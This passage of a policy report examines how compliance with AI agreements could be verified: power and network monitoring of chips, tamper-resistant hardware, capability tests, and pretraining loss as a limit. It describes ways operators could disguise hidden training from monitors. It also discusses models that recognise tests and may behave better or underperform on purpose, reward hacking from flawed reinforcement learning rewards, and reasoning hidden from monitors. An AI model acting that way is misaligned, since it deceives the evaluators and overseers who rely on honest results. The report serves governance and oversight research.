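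*TOPLOC* (2025) instead has the provider save compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, designed to tolerate small numerical differences. This adds little work, but *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that fingerprints of this kind show only that the model *could* process the text in that way, since the provider might have written the text by other means and run it through the model afterwards.

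A zero-knowledge proof would give a mathematical guarantee without revealing the weights. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that a system called zkLLM can produce such a proof in less than 15 minutes for models with up to 13 billion weights. That might be fast enough for spot checks, but not for checking every answer from a service that handles millions of questions a day.

### Recognising training by its power use

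Reruns require the developer to hand over records, but power readings may be enough to distinguish training from inference without them. In each training step, a chip runs the model forwards, works backwards to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, and then updates the weights. Inference involves only the forward pass. During the update, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory, so its power use drops briefly. In a large cluster, the chips also pause together about once a second to exchange results, and the whole building's power use rises and falls with them.

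Researchers have tested detectors of this kind at three levels. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around the power cable of an H200, the H100's successor. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe to monitor a chip for hours at a time. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a single meter for a whole data centre.

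| Study | Evidence | Ordinary training | Disguised training | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU | 98.2% of all runs classified correctly; 3.06% false positives | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases | Readings that the operator cannot alter |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings, plus 680 of disguised training | 97% classified correctly | At least 99% detected for three of four methods; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule | A probe on each chip's power cable |
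| Kimpson | 23.4 hours on one chip | At least 99.9% of five-second windows detected | All 188 hidden episodes detected, typically within 3 seconds | A probe and a trustworthy recording of permitted work |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated five-minute readings | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | As few as 27% of readings detected, but at least 87% of runs within a day | One meter that takes two readings a second |

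Rahman and Tajdari's experiments used about 117 GPU-hours, which would cost a few hundred dollars to rent. Their method does not slow the chips down, but the readings reach the Verifier through software that the operator controls, so she would need secure hardware to protect them. An external probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install and guard it.

Unlike the others, Kimpson's approach needs no examples of forbidden work. The Verifier records the chip while it does the work the operator has declared, then looks for later activity that differs from the recording. The method therefore depends on an accurate recording. In one test with a faulty recording, the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no alarm on permitted work, so it appeared to be working normally. A Verifier can find this fault by testing the monitor on known training. The working version flagged all of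 this training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17 per cent.

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate 32,000 chips would produce about 3,600 false alarms an hour. A Verifier would have to combine the readings, for example by investigating only when many connected chips raise an alarm together. Neither Kimpson nor Gargiulo and Kulp tested more than one chip. Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded no reinforcement learning, which looks more like inference than other training does, so their detector might miss it more often.

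The data-centre meter is the most practical of these instruments, because a site needs only one, but the evidence that it works is the weakest. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real cluster and generated all their readings with a model. The meter also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm would trigger it.

An operator may try to avoid detection by changing the pattern of the work or by interfering with the measurements. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The most effective one against the data-centre meter did not slow the chips, but in small experiments the model needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to learn as much. If that holds for large runs, a secret run of 10^26 operations would need between 1.9 and 3.7 × 10^26 when disguised, and so more chips or more time under observation.

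#### How much work the chips did

Power readings are much better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing than how much. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that the energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. The operator controls all three, and an outside meter measures none of them. Using measurements on A100s, the generation before the H100, the paper calculates that in the worst case a meter might fail to rule out hidden computing equal to 116 per cent of what the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster format.

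That is an upper limit, and it assumes every unknown favours the cheating developer. But Kimpson and colleagues also found a schedule that hid at least 41 per cent of the machine's capacity. Comparing declared GPU-hours with an electricity bill can therefore catch a careless developer, but not one that adjusts how much energy its chips use per operation.

The limit falls sharply, to 5.9 per cent, if the Verifier can also rerun the declared work under the same conditions and the operator accepts further restrictions. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, that still equals the work of 5,900 chips running at full speed.

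#### Network traffic

In a large training run the chips constantly exchange updates to the model, so a device on the network cables could check whether the traffic fits the declared work. Such devices are mostly still proposals. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that researchers have suggested using programmable network cards to observe training, but that nobody has published a design for fingerprinting the data as it passes.

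*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests limiting the traffic instead. Chips could work in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to customers but not the updates exchanged in a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the cables, but not see any code or recognise what the chips were doing. Limiting traffic this way would require only minor changes to existing technology.

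### Security inside and around the chip

The snapshots in Shavit's plan are of little use if the chip's owner can change the firmware that saves them. Secure boot, the usual protection, stops a chip from starting unless its system software has an approved digital signature. The manufacturer normally gives this approval, but Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer that power to a Verifier.

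A second feature, Confidential Computing, lets a chip work on encrypted information from several parties and release only the result. The Verifier could supply a test and the developer a model, and neither would see the other's contribution. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of it. The UK AI Security Institute has tried some of them in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. However, Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break the current versions.

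Another option is to put the security in a separate device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor, which would check the chip's work and could also enforce rules on it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes some enclosures that show visible signs of tampering and others that disable the chip if someone tampers with them. One enclosure could hold anything from a single chip to a whole rack.

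Manufacturers have used such enclosures for decades to protect small security processors, including those that handle encryption keys. AI chips are harder to enclose because they produce far more heat, and any path that lets the heat out may also weaken the seal. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers have not yet tested anti-tamper techniques extensively on such chips.

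### Six layers of verification

Because each of these methods has known weaknesses, Baker and colleagues propose using several at once. They group them into six layers:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips keep protected traces of their work for confidential analysis | The Verifier has to trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
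| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | The most thorough versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Sensors outside the chips | Reruns check the declared work, and measurements such as power use show whether it accounts for the total | Technical problems remain, and reruns need a trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Everyone involved may be loyal to the employer |
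| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for contradictions | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | Governments collect information through agents, hacking and intercepted messages | Others cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues designed each layer to address all four of the Verifier's questions, including whether there are hidden clusters. In the earlier example, the search for hidden clusters was the weakest check, with a 30 per cent chance of success. If a whistleblower programme independently had the same chance of revealing such a cluster, the chance that at least one of the two would find it would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 per cent. Three more independent methods, each with a 30 per cent chance, would raise this to 83 per cent.

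The calculation works only if the layers fail for different reasons. A chip's snapshots and its built-in power readings both depend on its firmware, so a flaw there could defeat both, and the second layer would add almost nothing. An engineer who reports her employer does not depend on the firmware. The three layers that rely on people are also the only ones that could start soon without much new technology, although their success rate is hard to estimate.

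### Chip makers, secrets and the time needed

A government may not trust a chip from a foreign manufacturer to report on its owner, since the manufacturer could have built in a secret way to control the chip or steal information from it. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing the designs of the security features and scanning finished chips to confirm that they match, but they list both as problems that still need research. With external sensors, the government wouldn't have to trust the chip maker, but it would have to trust whoever makes the sensors. A power meter is much simpler than an AI chip, though, and both sides could take one apart.

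Developers worry that inspectors will learn their secrets. A trusted cluster or Confidential Computing can limit the Verifier's result to a pass or a fail, so very little can leak. Power readings may also expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical measurements to recover a model's structure and weights. A slower sensor should reveal less, and Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector worked nearly as well when they kept only one measurement in 256. A Verifier may therefore not need the detail most useful to a thief.

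*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concluded in November 2024 that most of the methods it reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. According to the paper, one kind of guarantee processor could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. Two years later, Kimpson and colleagues write in their study of hidden computing that tamper-resistant readings and verifiable monitoring firmware still do not exist.

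Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. One of their schemes would install simple, single-purpose verification devices in data centres and send the analysis to a data centre that all parties have checked. They find that many agreements need no speculative advances in technology, and that existing hardware is enough for some of them. They also accept that other agreements would need major investment in equipment, so the two reports differ more on how discouraging the work is than on how much is needed.

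Until the equipment exists, inspectors can do some of the checks it would do. Of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include on-site inspectors, four include monitoring devices on or beside the chips, and only three include reruns. If inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, Koopmanschap and Barten would have them switch the chips off and keep checking that they stay off. This requires no new technology, but the owner cannot use the chips, even for work that the agreement allows.

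## Why capabilities and content are harder to verify

A verifier can rerun part of a computation to establish that a particular model gave a particular answer, but she still won't know whether the answer was acceptable, what else the model can do, or whether its abilities are dangerous. Rules on AI can depend on any of these judgements, and each needs different evidence.

Suppose a model writes a program for breaking into a bank's network. A tester can check whether the program works by running it on a copy of the network. But whether the answer was acceptable depends partly on who asked, since the bank may have hired the user to look for weaknesses. How dangerous the program is depends on things outside the model, such as how well banks defend themselves and what criminals could already do without the model.

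### Judging content

Legal standards for content often depend on the judgment of the people applying them. In *Miller v. California* (1973), the US Supreme Court set the test for obscenity that American courts still use. A jury must decide whether the average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex, whether the work shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and whether it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

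Courts can disagree about whether a work is obscene. In 1972, a Georgia jury convicted a cinema manager for showing the film *Carnal Knowledge*, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1974 after the justices watched the film and concluded that it was not patently offensive.

Disagreement of this kind is measurable. Ross and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, asked two groups of internet users whether a set of German tweets about refugees were hate speech. One group read a definition first. The definition shifted people's opinions towards it but did not make them agree with one another more. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

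α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. In this study it stayed below 0.3. If two raters would disagree on half the tweets by chance, an alpha of 0.3 means that they disagree on 35 per cent of them.

If an AI company reports that one answer in a thousand is unacceptable, that figure depends partly on who rated the answers, and a second team could in good faith get a different figure from the same transcripts. More detailed instructions should help raters agree, but much of the judgement then falls to whoever writes the instructions. Some content rules avoid this problem, such as a ban on copies of a known illegal image, which software can check by comparing the output with the original.

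### Why a test gives a lower bound

What a model can do is more a matter of fact than whether its output is acceptable. If a model completes a task, it can do that task under the conditions of the test. A failure is harder to interpret, because the tester may have phrased the request badly, left out a tool the model needed, or stopped the attempt too early. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

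An inspector who knows how many chips there are can calculate the maximum number of operations they can perform in a given time, but no tester can set a similar upper limit on a model's capabilities.

Chance makes failures even less informative. A model that succeeds on average once in 50 attempts will fail ten times in a row about 82 per cent of the time (0.98^10), so a tester who tries ten times will probably report that it can't do the task. A criminal who lets it try 100 times has about an 87 per cent chance of at least one success.

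#### How much compute the model may use

Most tests stop an AI agent after a fixed number of tokens, which limits the compute it can use on a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised this limit step by step and recorded how the success rate changed.

In AISI's own set of narrow hacking tasks, agents could solve about 8 per cent only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more, and some of these took up to 50 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports similar results on public benchmarks. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering by about 25 per cent. Raising it to 5 million improved performance on mathematical and academic questions by about 22 per cent.

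Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones a regulator most wants to know about. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

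The effect on headline results is large. Testers often summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given reliability. AISI calculated horizons for hacking tasks at 80 per cent reliability:

| | Limit of 2.5 million tokens | Limit of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The frontier as a whole | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

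The token limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Newer models make better use of extra tokens than older models do, so the trend over the past year is about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit. AISI previously estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, using the lower limit.

Extra compute doesn't always raise scores. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual limit. AISI thinks more tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code. A score that has levelled off is better evidence of a real limit on ability than a single score, but it applies only to the prompts and tools the testers used, and a better tool might raise the score again.

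#### When the model succeeds

A success removes most of these doubts, because it shows that the model has the skill, however the testers phrased the request. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. AISI had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

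The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same network, which is much weaker evidence that it could not have done.

AISI tested the two newer models with their safeguards switched off and no security team defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The result therefore doesn't show how they would do against a company whose staff were watching. AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. That rating is a judgement about danger, so it also depends on what defenders can do and who can get access to the models.

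### Models that recognise a test

Testers usually assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. This assumption becomes doubtful if the model can distinguish the two, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Such a model might behave better than usual during a test, or deliberately do worse on a dangerous task.

In December 2026 Anthropic published results from an automated audit that scored four new models on misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. Claude Fable 5.2, built on the strongest pretrained model of the four, had the lowest, and therefore best, score. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for evaluation awareness. The audit alone cannot show whether Fable 5.2 behaves better than the others or is better at noticing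 audits.

Testers can look for signs of deliberate failure in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also gained confidence in its results from OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist". Those answers may well have been true, but this evidence depended on the developer's word. Reviewing a model's reasoning also depends on being able to read it, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became somewhat harder to read.

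### What METR's evidence on Anthropic means

Better access solves only part of the problem. METR had unusually close contact with Anthropic when it assessed the company, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

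METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) led its news report with this figure, although METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence was the growth of Anthropic's scores on a capability index that combines many benchmarks. The result depends on how METR analysed them:

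| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny reports that, according to METR, the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent.

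Other people accepted the acceleration but disagreed about its cause. In a comment on the ongoing page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar acceleration in 2024, when OpenAI began large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's acceleration came in late 2025, so it might be the same one-off gain from the same method, a year later. If AI agents had sped up research on top of that gain, one might expect the frontier to have accelerated twice, to about four times its original pace, but nostalgebraist sees no sign of that.

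Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings at face value. He now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate all AI research, and moderately more likely that progress will then continue to accelerate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a doubling was roughly what he already believed. He was more surprised that other experts were surprised, and notes that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

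These disagreements matter for policy because a one-off gain from reinforcement learning would soon run out, while gains from AI speeding up its own development might not. The redacted evidence might help settle them, but METR writes that its staff and Anthropic's researchers, who had seen it, were very unsure how to combine it.

#### From a speedup to a danger

METR and Anthropic also disagreed about whether the speedup was large enough to warrant concern. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

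Part of the disagreement was about how to describe nearly the same number. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Both descriptions fit 1.97, and the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. By contrast, if a company had a limit of 2 million GPU-hours and its log showed 1.97 million, an auditor could report that it had complied.

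### Capability as a single number

Someone who wants to regulate capability directly could reply that capability can also be expressed as a number. Developers already publish such numbers, and if regulators agreed on one, a limit on it might be almost as easy to check as a limit on compute.

The best-known candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its statistical model gives every AI model a capability *C*, and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score on a benchmark is

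score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score about 27 per cent, one with 140 should score 50 per cent, and one with 150 about 73 per cent. A computer searches for the values of capability (*C*), difficulty (*D*) and slope (*a*) that best fit all the known scores. Two models tested on different benchmarks can then receive comparable capability values, provided that enough other models link those benchmarks. When models score nearly full marks on an old benchmark, a harder one can replace it on the same scale.

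Scores on Epoch AI's index have a margin of error. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, so it would be unclear whether the model exceeded a legal limit of 155. The index's scale also depends on the statistical model. A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy at any site, but a rise from 130 to 140 on the index need not be the same increase in ability as a rise from 140 to 150.

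The choice of benchmarks matters more. Epoch AI found evidence of an acceleration in AI progress in other metrics, but not in an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, which showed a single steady trend. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, and developers may not have trained their models for such restricted conditions. An index with many tests like WeirdML would therefore show slower recent progress than one with few.

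Average scores can also rise while performance on some tasks falls. In AISI's experiments, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the task set. A regulator worried about one ability could not assume from a higher index that this ability had improved.

An index also gives only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because each test that goes into it does. Anthropic uses an internal version called AECI, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. But 机器之心 notes that Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one, so some or all of the three-point gap may come from elicitation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research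 are getting harder to measure as they improve.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a more exact number, and it needs no prompts, tools or raters. The tester takes a text that the model has not seen and records the probability that the model gives to each token, based on the tokens before it. For a text of *N* tokens:

loss = −(1 ÷ *N*) × the sum of ln *p*(token | earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^loss

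Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss, which is their average, is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

Anyone who calculates the same model's loss on the same text, split into tokens the same way, should get the same result apart from rounding. An auditor could therefore check a declared loss about as reliably as she could count chips, if the developer let her run the model.

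#### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that the industry use this measure to slow down together. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers are mostly using an intelligence that comes from training models to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. If new abilities come mainly from better prediction, a falling loss can be a sign of abilities that nobody has yet written a test for. 机器之心 adds that the measure does not saturate as benchmarks do, and that a developer can take it before reinforcement learning, which is possibly a risky stage.

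Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when OpenAI's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know which abilities they will be. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitoring of models' written reasoning.

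OpenAI was already close to that range. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had 0.732.

#### A sevenfold acceleration

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for METR. The data cover 13 models, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 4 to 10 times. At the newer rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four.

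The capability indices did not accelerate nearly as much, and METR has offered one of several explanations. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note of 5 December, which suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Benchmark scores depend on that skill, but loss does not measure it. METR calls this a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual reports.

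Another possible explanation for the steep fall is that OpenAI was catching up, in which case the fall need not continue. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. The company may have fixed its problems, applied its accumulated improvements all at once and then used the extra compute it had acquired in the meantime. This seems at least as plausible as a lasting sevenfold acceleration, and gw thinks METR should have discussed it.

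The shape of the curve could even come from how it was measured. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions this worry, raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, but doubts it. OpenAI admits that its held-out text is small. It also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not be adjusted for this.

#### Which text and which tokens

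A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it, and its loss on code may not fall at the same rate as its loss on biology papers. OpenAI used its own private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. If OpenAI published the code, anyone with access to the models could check the result. But the code might then end up in the training data, and the loss would fall because the model had been trained on it.

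The loss also depends on the number of tokens, because the formula divides by it. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 120 for each. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A common limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than equally good OpenAI models.

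A simple solution to this problem is to divide by the number of characters in the passage instead. Three defenders of the proposal soon replied that adjusting for tokens was not hard and that Pachocki had not proposed a specific rule. Davidmanheim accepts that an adjustment is possible but objects that OpenAI left others to explain why a fair rule would need one.

### Kaplan's answer

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve, which falls from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. These figures are much lower than OpenAI's, but each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves.

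*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In the same article, Kaplan praises loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

#### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss does not include what a model learns afterwards. The clearest evidence is a set of models that had similar losses but very different scores on AECI:

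| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually indicates the least a model can do but not the most. Loss therefore has the same weakness as an ordinary test, even though measuring it involves no elicitation.

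The most recent models fit Pachocki's idea better. Between August and November 2026, the loss of Anthropic's unreleased models fell from 0.238 to 0.231 and then 0.225, while their AECI scores rose from 175.8 to 181.8 and 186.3. The order still isn't perfect, since Claude Opus 5.5 had a worse loss than the August model (0.243) but a slightly higher score (177.4). That 1.6-point gap may be noise, though the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is probably too large to explain that way.

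#### Gaming the measure

A company under a limit would also want its loss to look worse than it is. Kaplan's examples of how it could do this include changing how the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) falls at the end of pretraining, adding a second training objective, and measuring the loss on text in an unfamiliar format. None of these has to weaken the finished model. Customers don't choose a model by its pretraining loss, so making the loss worse would do the company almost no harm. To get a lower capability score, the company would have to sell a weaker product or lie about its results, and Kaplan thinks an auditor would find the lie more easily.

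In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman calls perplexity very easy to game and says he would rather limit compute. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible measures, unless a company deliberately sabotages its result on a known text. Compute is harder to disguise, because a company that wants to appear to use fewer chips has to hide the physical chips or stop using them.

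#### More reinforcement learning on weaker models

Kaplan's third concern is that companies could respond to a limit on pretraining alone by applying much more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and if the reward in one of them is flawed, intense training can teach the model to maximise its score instead of doing what its developers want.

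As evidence that strong pretraining is safer, he offers the automated audit in which Fable 5.2 did best. The misalignment scores fall steadily as the pretrained models get stronger:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. It covers four models from one company, and Fable 5.2's evaluation awareness might explain some of its lead. He also accepts the opposing worry that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which would make them harder to monitor. The argument about incentives is stronger than the data, because companies would predictably put more effort into whatever a limit didn't cover.

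Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score measured after all training, such as the ECI. He would also test whether models can evade monitoring and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the figures, including those for models unavailable to the public. These measures would cover far more of what regulators care about than loss does, but several have the problems of elicitation and interpretation that loss avoids. METR's work at Anthropic shows that the speedup in AI research is hard to measure, even for evaluators who spend eleven weeks inside the company.

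### Exact numbers that depend on choices

Compute and capability differ only in degree in how easily they can be verified, because measures of both rest on conventions. For compute, someone has to set the rate for converting hours on one chip into hours on another and decide which jobs count as research. A loss figure can be more exact than an estimate of compute from an electricity bill. If a regulator fixed the text, tokens and benchmarks in advance, as she could fix the conversion rates, two auditors would get nearly the same loss and similar index scores.

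They would be less sure what the agreed figure meant. A poor conversion rate for chips may make the total wrong by a factor of two, but engineers can measure the chips and correct it. If the benchmarks miss an important ability, the mistake may go unnoticed until someone discovers the ability in use. The error can also be large, as with GPT-4o and o3, whose losses differed by only 0.002.

It is also hard for an auditor to know whether a company has shown her all its models. She can calculate the loss of any model the company hands over, but a model is a file, and a better one may exist on another server. Anthropic had at least three unreleased models between August and November 2026, and tests of its public products would have missed all of them. The auditor would need to account for the chips that could have trained a large model to be confident that she has seen every one.

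## How well compute tracks capability

Accounting for the world's large clusters would reveal every dangerous model only if building one required a large cluster. Until about 2024, the most capable models were usually those trained with the most compute, and researchers had formulas that described the relationship. Developers have since learned to get the same abilities from much less compute. They also improve models in ways that the usual count of training operations doesn't include.

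### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's pretraining loss from the resources that went into it. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), who trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

loss = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from limits on the model's size and on the amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

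The same two quantities give the compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four more. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which activate only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, *N* is the number of active parameters.

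DeepMind's models Gopher and Chinchilla show how the formulas work:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Penalty for model size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

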